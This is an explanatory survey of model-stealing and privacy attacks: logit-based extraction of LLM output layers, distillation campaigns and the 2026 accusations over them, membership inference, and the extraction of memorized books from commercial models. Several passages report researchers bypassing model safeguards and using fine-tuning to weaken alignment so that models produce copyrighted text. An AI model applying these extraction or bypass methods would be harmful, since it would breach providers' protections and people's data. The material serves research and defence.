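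Many language models use GELU and SiLU, activation functions that curve smoothly and have no kinks. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) uses that curvature to recover the direction of each neuron's weights, though not their scale. The attack targets a feed-forward block, one of the repeated components of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) attacks a variant of this block that multiplies two sets of values together. It compares the block's outputs for an input and for that input's negative. Both attacks require the attacker to feed numbers directly into one block and read the numbers that come out, and a customer who types text into a complete model can do neither.

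Other researchers are trying to relax the remaining assumptions. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) both address attackers who don't know the architecture. The second concerns convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images and apply the same small set of weights across the whole picture.

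### The last layer of a language model

Text causes a further problem for these attacks, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount such as 0.001. Language models also contain components that the ReLU attacks can't handle, such as attention, which combines information from different parts of a text. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) therefore starts with the last layer instead of the first.

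To choose the next token (usually a word or part of a word), a language model condenses the text so far into a hidden vector, a list of h numbers. It multiplies this vector by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary, which gives every token a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. The hidden vector is much shorter than the list of scores. In one version of Meta's LLaMA, h is 4,096, while the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

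The scores therefore can't vary freely. Suppose h is 2 and the vocabulary has four words. Two prompts produce the score vectors (1, 2, 3, −1) and (3, 1, 4, 2). A third prompt gives the first two words a score of 2 each. If the third vector is s times the first plus t times the second, then

s + 3t = 2 and 2s + t = 2,

which gives s = 0.8 and t = 0.4. The whole vector must be (2, 2, 4, 0), and the attacker can check the last two scores. If h were 3, this prediction would usually fail.

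In general, the number of independent score vectors, known as the rank, stops growing when it reaches h, the model's width. Rounding adds small errors to real scores, so the researchers looked for the point where additional independent directions became negligible. They tested six freely available models and came within one dimension of the true width for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

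The attacker can also recover the matrix from these vectors, but only up to an unknown h × h transformation. In the example, the attacker could take the first two score vectors as the matrix's columns and (0.8, 0.4) as the hidden vector for the third prompt. But if the real columns were twice as long and the real hidden numbers half as large, every score would be the same. The real columns could also be mixtures of the attacker's columns, with the hidden numbers changed to match.

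Commercial services didn't return complete score vectors. Some returned log-probabilities for the five most likely words and let customers add a bias to any word's score. A large enough bias put an unlikely word in the top five. Once the known bias is subtracted, the difference between two words' log-probabilities equals the difference between their scores. An attacker could therefore assemble the complete vector from many answers.

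The researchers ran the attack on OpenAI models with the company's permission. OpenAI confirmed the widths they found and asked them not to publish the widths of the GPT-3.5 models. The researchers recovered the matrix only for ada and babbage, and the other prices in the last column are estimates.

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
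| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 |

The width is a clue to a model's total size, which companies often keep secret. The matrix is only a small part of the model. In the smallest LLaMA, it would contain about 131 million of the roughly seven billion parameters, or 2%. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer they had recovered. They also saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, because the steps before the last one aren't linear.

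### Changes to the interfaces

After the researchers warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in ways like those the paper proposes. A provider can remove the bias setting or replace it with a list of words the model must not use. Either would stop this attack, but customers use biases for legitimate purposes, such as keeping an answer to a fixed format.

Forbidding customers to combine biases with log-probabilities is less restrictive. Attackers can still use biases alone, by finding how much bias a word needs to become the model's first choice, but the attack then becomes about ten times as expensive. That would raise the table's $8,000 estimate to around $80,000. OpenAI made a similar change in 2023, when it stopped giving customers log-probabilities for the words of their own prompts.

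A provider can also make the model look wider than it is. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues added extra columns to GPT-2 Small's output matrix and multiplied them by random noise, which made its scores look like those of a model 1,024 wide. The noise was too weak to affect the model's predictions much. The extra columns mislead the attacker about the width but don't hide everything the scores reveal.

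### Learning low-rank language models

The output matrix limits the scores for one next word. Theorists have asked what happens if a similar limit applies to everything a model might write. They describe this limit using a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible continuation, where each entry is the probability of that continuation after that beginning. A model has low rank if every row is a combination of the same few rows.

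A hidden Markov model with two hidden states, A and B, is a simple example. Its current state determines the probabilities of the next word and the next state. If some beginning leaves it in state A with probability 0.7, then the probability of any continuation is 0.7 times its probability from A plus 0.3 times its probability from B. Every row is therefore a mixture of the same two rows, however long the beginning is.

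An attacker can't list the probability of every continuation, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ continuations of ten tokens. But *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) gives an efficient algorithm that learns any low-rank model if the attacker can choose the beginning of a text and ask about what follows. An earlier method worked only for low-rank models that met an extra condition.

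*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) brings the theory closer to real systems by using scores instead of probabilities and requiring only that the rank be approximately low. It proves that an attacker who can query the scores can learn such a model in polynomial time with polynomially many queries. The paper presents this setting as a reasonable approximation of modern language models.

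Polynomial growth can still require far too many queries to be practical. For example, an algorithm that needed the fourth power of the rank in queries would need a trillion for a model of rank 1,000. The theorem also assumes access to scores, which many services restrict. It is consistent with the cryptographic proofs that some functions are hard to learn from queries, because any model that computed such a function would have too high a rank for the algorithm to learn it efficiently.

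### Which steps depend on the architecture

The attack on ReLU networks depends heavily on the architecture because it needs an activation function with a sharp bend and layers that the attacker can remove one at a time. It fails on a smooth activation function, although an attacker may be able to exploit the function's curvature instead. The attack on word scores depends much less on the architecture, since it works on any model whose last step multiplies a vector by a matrix with more rows than columns, whether or not the earlier layers form a transformer. A developer could prevent it by adding a wide nonlinear layer before the scores, but that layer would take a lot of computation to run. The theorems about low-rank models don't depend on the architecture at all, because they assume only a pattern in the answers.

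Even the ReLU attack uses the architecture only through its effect on the answers, as the equal-answers proof implies. Another program with the same outputs would have kinks in the same places and lead the attacker to the same weights, even if it didn't store them. The size of today's language models and their use of words as inputs also hinder exact recovery, and no published query attack has recovered a commercial language model beyond its last layer.

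## Copying a model's abilities by training on its answers

Most competitors want a model's skills, such as writing working code or solving problems, and don't need its parameters. They can try to pass these skills on to their own model by distillation, which means training it on the other model's answers. Rounded scores and smooth activation functions make the weights harder to recover, but they don't hinder distillation because it needs only ordinary text.

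### Agreement and skill

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways to judge a copy. Fidelity is the probability that the copy gives the same label as the target, Pr[copy(x) = target(x)], for inputs x of the kind the attacker cares about. Task accuracy is the probability that the copy gives the correct label y, Pr[copy(x) = y].

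Fidelity (matching the target's answers) and accuracy (giving correct answers) conflict whenever the target makes mistakes. Suppose the target labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly. A copy that repeats all its answers has a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 90%. A copy that labels 950 correctly must disagree with the target on at least 50 images, so its fidelity is at most 95%. An attacker looking for inputs that fool the target needs fidelity, because the copy must share the target's weaknesses. A competitor wants accuracy, because a copy that makes fewer mistakes is more useful to customers.

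A copy can become accurate with very few queries to its target. Jagielski and colleagues trained two target models and gave an attacker the training images without their labels. The attacker queried each target for labels on some of the images. Ordinary training used only these labeled images, while a method called MixMatch also trained the copy on its own guessed labels for the rest.

| Training method | Queries | Accuracy on house numbers (SVHN) | Accuracy on small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
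|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 250 | 79.3% | 53.4% |
| MixMatch | 250 | 95.8% | 88.0% |
| MixMatch | 4,000 | 97.1% | 93.3% |
| The target itself | – | 97.4% | 95.8% |

The attacker did well here because the unlabelled images came from the target's own training set. Jagielski and colleagues also tried to copy an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram photographs that the attacker didn't have. The target's top five predictions included the right label for 97.2% of test images. A copy trained on the target's answers for 1.3 million public images reached 94.3%, while the same network trained on the images' original labels reached 93.7%. Using the target's answers therefore closed only 0.6 points of the 3.5-point gap.

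High fidelity is harder to achieve by training. In an experiment on small pictures of clothes, copies agreed with the target on only 93.4% of test images, even though the attacker had the target's exact training images and settings. On random inputs, agreement fell to 60.2%. The differences come from random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, which the attacker can't infer from the target's answers. Recovering the weights directly avoids this problem in cases where it works.

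### From prompts to a trained copy

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, give a formal description of distillation as an attack. The attacker sends prompts x₁, …, x_N to the target M and stores the answers. The attacker then looks for a model M′ that minimizes

Σ L(M′(xᵢ), M(xᵢ)),

where L measures how much the two answers differ. In practice there is usually a filtering step between collecting the answers and training on them.

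The choice of prompts largely determines what the copy learns. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) made two data sets from ChatGPT's answers. For the first, they took ten questions with answers from Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions used for testing, and had ChatGPT produce about 6,000 more in the same style. The second covered whatever people happened to ask, and combined about 50,000 conversations that users had shared on a website with about 37,000 answers from other public sources. The researchers didn't have to query ChatGPT for the second set, because other people had already posted the answers.

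Some of the collected answers will be wrong or useless. The simplest filter keeps only those whose final result is correct. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) compares this with several alternatives, such as giving the teacher the right answer after a mistake and asking it to correct its reasoning. Repairing or replacing faulty reasoning improved the student, but consistently giving the teacher the answers made the results worse. A teacher that knows the answer in advance may produce an explanation that doesn't show how to find it.

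Attackers can also give more weight to the answers that would teach the student most. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates the value v of each answer by how much a small training step on it would improve the student at the task. Each answer then gets a weight proportional to e^(ηv), where η controls how strongly the weighting favors high-value answers. With η = 2, if one answer has v = 1 and another has v = 0, the first gets 88% of their combined weight. This weighting also helps attackers when the provider has altered some answers to make them less useful for training.

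The student then learns to predict each answer one token at a time. If it gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.25, its penalty is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. Training adjusts the student's parameters to raise that probability, and at 0.5 the penalty falls to about 0.69. Over millions of tokens, the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

This procedure uses no information about the teacher's layers or size, so the student can have a different architecture. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites research in which knowing the target's architecture raised fidelity but wasn't always necessary. A competitor that wants only the skill can start from whichever model it already has.

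### What reasoning traces add

Suppose a question asks how far Jack drives in nine years if he covers 37,000 miles every four months. A student trained only on the answer, 999,000 miles, has to work out which calculation connects it to the question. An example trace from Allouah and colleagues includes the calculation. A year has three four-month periods, so Jack drives 111,000 miles a year, and nine times that is 999,000. The student may already be able to do each step, and the trace shows it which steps to combine. The trace also gives the student many more tokens to learn from than the answer alone does.

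Allouah and colleagues tested how much difference this makes using a student model with three billion parameters. On GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, the student scored 3.43% after training on questions and final answers, and between 52% and 55% after training on reasoning from commercial frontier models. On MATH, a harder collection, the score rose only from 11.25% to between 12% and 16%.

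The GSM8K result may overstate how much the student learned from its teachers, because training on bare answers teaches a model to reply without working anything out, which could suppress an ability it already had. The small gain on MATH suggests that traces can't make up for everything a small model lacks. But Allouah and colleagues found that students learned something even from the reasoning summaries that commercial services show in place of the full trace.

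Longer traces don't always train better students. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* reports that longer reasoning made students noticeably worse in its experiments, where computer memory was limited. For some tasks, the answer already contains most of the working. A finished program, for example, shows how to solve a programming problem, which may be why hiding traces did nothing to protect programming ability in the DistillGuard tests.

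### How much ability transfers

The first careful tests on chatbots were discouraging for would-be copiers. Gudibande and colleagues trained models with between 1.5 billion and 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters initially judged about 70% of the copies' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but the copies did less well on tests of factual knowledge. The table shows scores on one such test, Natural Questions.

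| Training data | 7-billion-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| No ChatGPT answers | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The broad collection lowered both models' scores, while the 6,000 targeted examples closed almost two-thirds of the gap between the larger model and ChatGPT. The copies had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT wrote a list, the LLaMA model did so 13% of the time before training and 81% of the time after training on 150 million tokens. Raters who didn't check the facts could easily mistake a confident, well-organized answer for a correct one.

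Gudibande and colleagues concluded that copying ChatGPT broadly would take either a much better starting model or an enormous amount of varied data. Both are now easier to get, because freely available models have improved a great deal since 2023 and developers have published large collections of reasoning traces.

Good traces can also make up for a smaller data set. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes a trillion-parameter reasoning model whose developers used 100,000 of its traces to train two much smaller models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. These students outperformed similar ones trained on 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in early 2025. The developers were testing their own model. They also compared students only with other students, so the results don't show how much of either teacher's ability the students acquired, but they do show that distillation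 can work between models that differ greatly in size and design.

However, the strongest model isn't always the best teacher. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open language model Olmo 3, writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the leading open projects have struggled to update their methods to use the strongest models. A smaller, less obvious model often gives better results. A company that collects a leading model's answers still has to research which ones will improve its own model.

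### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of the distillation campaigns described earlier. It alleged more than 16 million exchanges in total, split very unevenly among the three.

| Company | Exchanges alleged | Abilities targeted | Evidence Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other answers, rewording politically sensitive replies | Request metadata that led to particular researchers |
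| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure and the timing of product plans |

Anthropic said it had high confidence in these identifications, but outsiders can't check them because its statement omits the account records and gives only one approximate example of the prompts.

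Other American developers made similar complaints that month. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American research. Google described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to copy its Gemini model's reasoning in languages other than English.

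The US government took up the accusation in April, when a White House memo claimed that distillation let foreign companies release models that seemed to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, as reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

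The agencies alleged that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. They also listed which American models each company had allegedly used and for what purpose, but did not include the underlying records.

The agencies say that DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. That can't be right for the original R1, which came out in early 2025, because GPT-5 wasn't released until August 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

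As immediate steps, the advisory recommends that providers monitor for suspicious use, change the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share evidence with one another. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists warning signs such as accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that reach their limits almost at once, and groups of accounts that act together. Providers might limit the depth of reasoning for suspected distillers or send them to a weaker model without telling them. The agencies want providers to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model, since they could otherwise test a degraded version without knowing it. Ordinary customers suspected by mistake wouldn't get the same warning.

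The agencies also suggest adding noise to answers through differential privacy. The noise may make a copy less accurate, but differential privacy's formal guarantee protects training records, not the model's abilities.

### The replies and a counter-accusation

China's embassy in the United States dismissed the April memo as "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. After the September advisory, embassy spokesperson Liu Chang called the claims a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry". Shepard's *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (2026), the Bloomberg report that quotes Liu, adds that the six companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment. The embassy's statement, as quoted there, objects to the politics of the accusation and doesn't address the details of any campaign.

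A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that the United States wants to keep both access to advanced AI and the competition around it in line with its own interests.

Another objection is that American developers also built their models from other people's work. Computer Weekly points out that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of more than seven million pirated books. Music publishers are suing the company for another $3 billion, and OpenAI faces a group of copyright cases in New York. Anthropic has argued that training on copyrighted works is lawful because the model puts them to a very different use. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese companies' conduct differed from their own, but none replied.

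Distillation of rivals' models also happens outside China. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. Lambert writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that American academics and developers of open models once worried about breaking the same terms of service, and that providers took no action against the smaller ones.

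These objections make the complaint look hypocritical, but they don't show that the alleged campaigns didn't happen. The two practices also differ in a way that matters to a provider, because a distiller usually needs continued access to the service, whereas a company that copies published books doesn't need the author to keep answering its questions. Anthropic's complaint is partly about the false accounts that the distillers allegedly used to get that access.

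### How much the copying contributed

Researchers disagree with the agencies mainly over how much distillation explains the Chinese companies' progress. The agencies say distillation allowed those companies to develop models faster and more cheaply. Anthropic says the companies' advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. An article on Just Security, a law and national security site, likewise argues that engineering alone doesn't explain China's apparent efficiency gains.

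Lambert thinks the contribution is useful but not crucial. He estimates that the exchanges alleged by Anthropic would total 150 to 400 billion tokens if each contained 10,000 to 25,000. That is far more than the 20 billion tokens used to train Olmo 3 on example answers, and he accepts that it could improve a model noticeably. It is also at least 1,000 times the largest data set that Gudibande and colleagues tested, so their finding that small-scale imitation mostly copies style may not apply to campaigns of this size.

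He considers DeepSeek's share negligible. The number of exchanges alone doesn't prove that, because the Ring-Zero developers trained strong students on only 100,000 traces. But those students were much smaller than their teacher. DeepSeek already had a leading reasoning model that it could use to generate traces, and the exchanges Anthropic describes covered several experiments.

Lambert mainly argues that distillation supplies only the early part of a modern model's training. Developers first train a model on example answers, then improve it by reinforcement learning. In the second stage, the model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The attempts must come from the model itself, so answers from Claude can't replace them. Generating them takes most of the computing power, which a distiller still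 has to supply. A stronger model can help with the scoring, as DeepSeek allegedly had Claude do, but Lambert doubts this makes much difference.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly describes answers from leading models as an excellent way to start teaching a model to reason, but not as the main source of Chinese developers' progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that an end to distillation would be a temporary setback, affecting independent companies more than large technology firms with plenty of their own data.

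The agencies say Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had any effect on K3. The agencies may have seen account records that Lambert hasn't, but readers can't tell who is right without those records.

Chinese models sometimes introduce themselves as Claude, which people take as a sign of distillation. Lambert's explanation is that these models learned to predict text containing Claude's name. But such text could also reach a training set from public websites, as ChatGPT conversations did in 2023. Even when the text comes from distillation, its presence doesn't show how much the model gained. Measuring that would require two training runs that differ only in whether they include the distilled data, and only the accused companies could do this.

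### Why the campaigns were hard to stop

If the allegations are true, the existing barriers delayed the distillers but didn't keep them out. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, its terms forbid this kind of use, and it was already banning accounts. The companies allegedly gained access through resellers and used several American providers at once.

Detection came too late to prevent most of the extraction. Anthropic says it discovered MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, the earliest detection Anthropic describes. Even so, Anthropic attributes more than 13 million exchanges to that campaign. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax allegedly switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within a day. Anthropic introduced its October 2026 defences after these campaigns, so the campaigns aren't evidence of how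 well those defences work.

Price was probably not much of a barrier either. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, the 150 to 400 billion tokens Lambert estimates would cost $1.5 million to $4 million. The agencies say the companies also saved money by buying subscriptions in bulk and sharing them. If the data were ten times as expensive, it would cost $15 million to $40 million. That might deter a small developer, but a company trying to compete with OpenAI or Google might still pay it.

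Lambert thinks it is almost impossible to stop distillation completely while providers sell open access to their models. A provider could offer its best model only inside its own products, but he doubts that any leading company will stop selling access to developers. Even if one did, distillers could use answers that customers had posted publicly, or train on answers from a strong model that anyone can download. The provider couldn't cut off either source by changing its own service.

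## Learning about the training data

Some attackers use distillation to copy what a model can do. Others want to know what data a model was trained on, such as whether a hospital used a particular patient's record or a company used a particular novel. They can often find out because a model tends to respond differently to records from its training data.

Training adjusts the parameters to lower the model's loss on the training records. The loss is −ln p, as in distillation, but for a classifier p is the probability the model gives the correct label. The adjustments lower the loss on new records only as far as those records resemble the training records. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier that labelled every training image correctly but only 92% of new ones.

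The difference is greatest for unusual records. When the researchers added images with random labels to the training data, they were much easier to detect than ordinary images. A model is unlikely to label a photograph of a frog as a truck unless it was trained on that photograph with that label.

### From shadow models to the likelihood-ratio test

*Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri et al., 2016) proposed that attackers learn this difference from models of their own. The attacker gathers data similar to the target's training data and trains several "shadow models" on parts of it. The attacker knows which records went into each shadow model, so they can query it with those records and with others, and label the answers "in" or "out". They then train a classifier to tell the two groups apart, and apply it to the target's answer on Anna's record.

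A much simpler rule is to call a record a member if the target's loss on it is below some threshold. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) found that this rule came close to the accuracy of the shadow-model attack.

The threshold has a serious weakness, because a model may have a low loss on an easy image even if it never trained on that image. On the 92% classifier, the rule was right for 60% of images overall. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the rule ranks as the most likely members, it was right only 48% of the time.

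Carlini and colleagues therefore set a separate standard for each record. The attacker trains many comparison models, half of them with the record and half without it, and notes the probability p that each assigns to the record's correct label. The attacker then converts each p to the score ln(p/(1 − p)), which roughly follows a bell curve. This gives one curve for models that trained on the record and another for models that didn't. Finally, the attacker queries the target model with the record, computes its score, and divides the height of the "with" curve at that score by the height of the "without" curve. A high ratio suggests that the record was in the target's training data.

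The table gives an invented example with two images. All the curves have a standard deviation of 1.

| | Unusual image | Easy image |
|---|---|---|
| Average score without the image in training | 2 | 6 |
| Average score with the image in training | 5 | 6.5 |
| Target's score | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Target's confidence in the correct label | 98.9% | 99.85% |
| Likelihood ratio | 20 | 1.1 |

A loss threshold would pick out the easy image first, because the target is more confident about it. Under the likelihood ratio, that confidence is almost no evidence that the target trained on the easy image, while the target's score on the unusual image is 20 times as likely if the target trained on that image as if it did not.

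Most of the computation runs on the attacker's own computers, and the target needs to answer very few queries. Carlini and colleagues generally used 256 comparison models, each taking about six minutes to train for small photographs. With one query per image, the attack found 5.6% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Querying slightly altered versions of the image raised this to 7.5% with two queries and 8.4% with 18, and 162 queries did no better. Rate limits and bans therefore offer little protection against an attacker checking one person's record.

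### Why false positives matter so much

Membership inference produces mostly false positives when few of the candidates are members, just as a provider's filter raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. For 100,000 candidates, the table compares an attack that finds 10% of members and wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members with one that finds 60% of members but wrongly flags 40% of non-members.

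| Attack | Members among the candidates | Correct accusations | False accusations | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% true positives, 0.1% false positives | 50,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 99% |
| 10% true positives, 0.1% false positives | 1,000 | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 60% true positives, 40% false positives | 50,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 60% |
| 60% true positives, 40% false positives | 1,000 | 600 | 39,600 | 1.5% |

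An attack's average accuracy doesn't show whether it can identify any user with certainty. Carlini and colleagues imagine one attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, and another that is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first does anyone real harm. Researchers therefore increasingly report the true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate.

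Carlini and colleagues compared earlier attacks with their own on two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes).

| Attack | Members found at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-10 | Same, CIFAR-100 | Average accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Same, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.4% | 78.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 0.3% | 1.6% | 59.6% | 74.5% |
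| Likelihood ratio | 8.4% | 27.6% | 63.8% | 82.6% |

The likelihood-ratio test is still a standard baseline. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) calls it the state of the art when the attacker can train enough comparison models. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) reports a method that improves the true-positive rate by over 25% at low false-positive rates.

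### Membership inference on language models

Training hundreds of comparison models takes little compute when the data are small photographs, but an enormous amount for language models. Most researchers therefore tried weaker attacks that need no comparison models. When these attacks did poorly, it was unclear whether the attacks were too weak or the language models were hard to attack.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested membership inference by training more than 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, with between 10 million and one billion parameters. They ran the likelihood-ratio test with 128 comparison models for each target. They mainly measured success by AUC, the chance that the attack scores a random member of the training data higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is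 no better than guessing.

The strongest available attack worked, but not well, on models that went through their training text once, with about 20 tokens per parameter. Its AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Carlini and colleagues object that AUC is an average, so it could hide a few records that the attack identifies with confidence. But when Hayes and colleagues checked the 1,000 records that the attack ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data, only 713 were. Picking records at random would have found about 500, because the model had trained on half of the candidates.

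Some earlier papers had reported an AUC of about 0.8 on much larger models. The researchers usually didn't know exactly what the models had trained on, so they treated texts from before a model's cutoff date as members and later texts as non-members. The two groups therefore differed in date and often in topic, and a program could separate them by looking for the names of recent events, without querying the model. Hayes and colleagues cite several papers that criticize this design, including *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). When researchers drew members and non-members from the same source, the same attacks often did barely better than guessing.

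Hayes and colleagues avoided the problem by dividing one collection of web text at random. Their results are the best guide to what an attacker could achieve, although their largest model was far smaller than today's commercial ones. An outsider couldn't afford to train 128 comparison models the size of a commercial model. The verdict on a single document is also often unreliable. Many verdicts flipped when the researchers changed the random order of the training data.

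### Recovering content

Membership inference requires the attacker to have the record already. Model inversion and reconstruction try to recover something the attacker doesn't have.

In model inversion, the attacker searches for an input that the model assigns to a chosen class with high confidence. Carlini and colleagues distinguish this from recovering individual training examples, because it reveals features shared by a whole class. The harm depends on the class. Inverting "cat" produces a generic cat, but each class in a face-recognition model is one person, so the shared features are that person's face. Tramèr and colleagues used model inversion to reconstruct faces from their substitute model.

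Reconstructing a particular record, such as a passage of text, is a separate risk from membership inference. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 records that their attack had correctly identified. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each record and calculated the probability that it would continue with the next 50. For the easiest record, this was about one in 100,000, so an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. They found no correlation between how easily they could detect a record and how easily they could extract it.

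*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can memorize a text that nobody can extract. A model has memorized a passage if it gives the passage a higher probability than its general knowledge of language would explain. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it falls quickly as the passage gets longer.

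| Typical probability of each correct token | Probability of 50 correct tokens in a row | Average number of attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 61% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 194 |
| 0.4 | 1 in 8 × 10¹⁹ | 8 × 10¹⁹ |

To set the probability above which a passage counts as memorized, Cooper and colleagues score comparable passages that the model can't have seen. With 999 such passages and a false-positive rate of 1%, a suspected passage must score higher than the tenth-highest of them. For 50-token passages from books, the thresholds for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. The passage in the table's last row would count as memorized, but no attacker could afford to extract it.

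Short matches are weak evidence of memorization because a model can often predict a few tokens of text it has never seen. On Wikipedia articles, the language model OLMo 2 32B correctly completed 7.54% of ten-token endings from its training data and 1.84% of endings it hadn't seen, so about 24% of the apparent memorization was ordinary prediction. The unseen articles were newer than the training data, so this comparison may have a milder form of the date problem that spoiled the membership tests. Claims of extraction usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

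### Books from commercial models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, showed that the problem extended to commercial systems. They extracted gigabytes of training text from models that anyone could download. ChatGPT's chatbot training made it much less likely to repeat such text, but they found an attack that made it do so 150 times as often.

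In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short opening passage and collected the continuation over many queries. They had to bypass safeguards to get Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 to begin. The table shows their best-known example, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

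| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

These figures are strong evidence of memorization because the researchers counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the original nearly exactly and in the right order. They also tested the four models on a novel published after the models' training had ended, and none could continue even its opening.

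The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table doesn't rank the models by risk. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its low figure may reflect the refusal more than how much it had memorized. *Harry Potter* was an extreme case. Most attempts recovered 10% or less of a book, even though the researchers mostly chose books that an earlier study found a Llama model had heavily memorized. Claude produced more than 94% of each of four books, two of them out of copyright.

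In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) report recovering up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. They first trained the models further, which weakened the safeguards. This goes beyond an oracle attack because the attacker changes the model, but several providers sell this kind of training to customers.

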